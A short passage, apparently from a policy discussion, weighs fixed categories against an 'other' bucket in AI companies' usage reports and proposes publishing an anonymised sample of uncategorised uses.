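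Fixed categories would let readers see whether medical use is growing or whether one company's model gets more of it than another's. But new uses that developers failed to predict would end up under "other". A company could keep the same main categories every year and also publish a sample of the "other" uses, with personal details removed.
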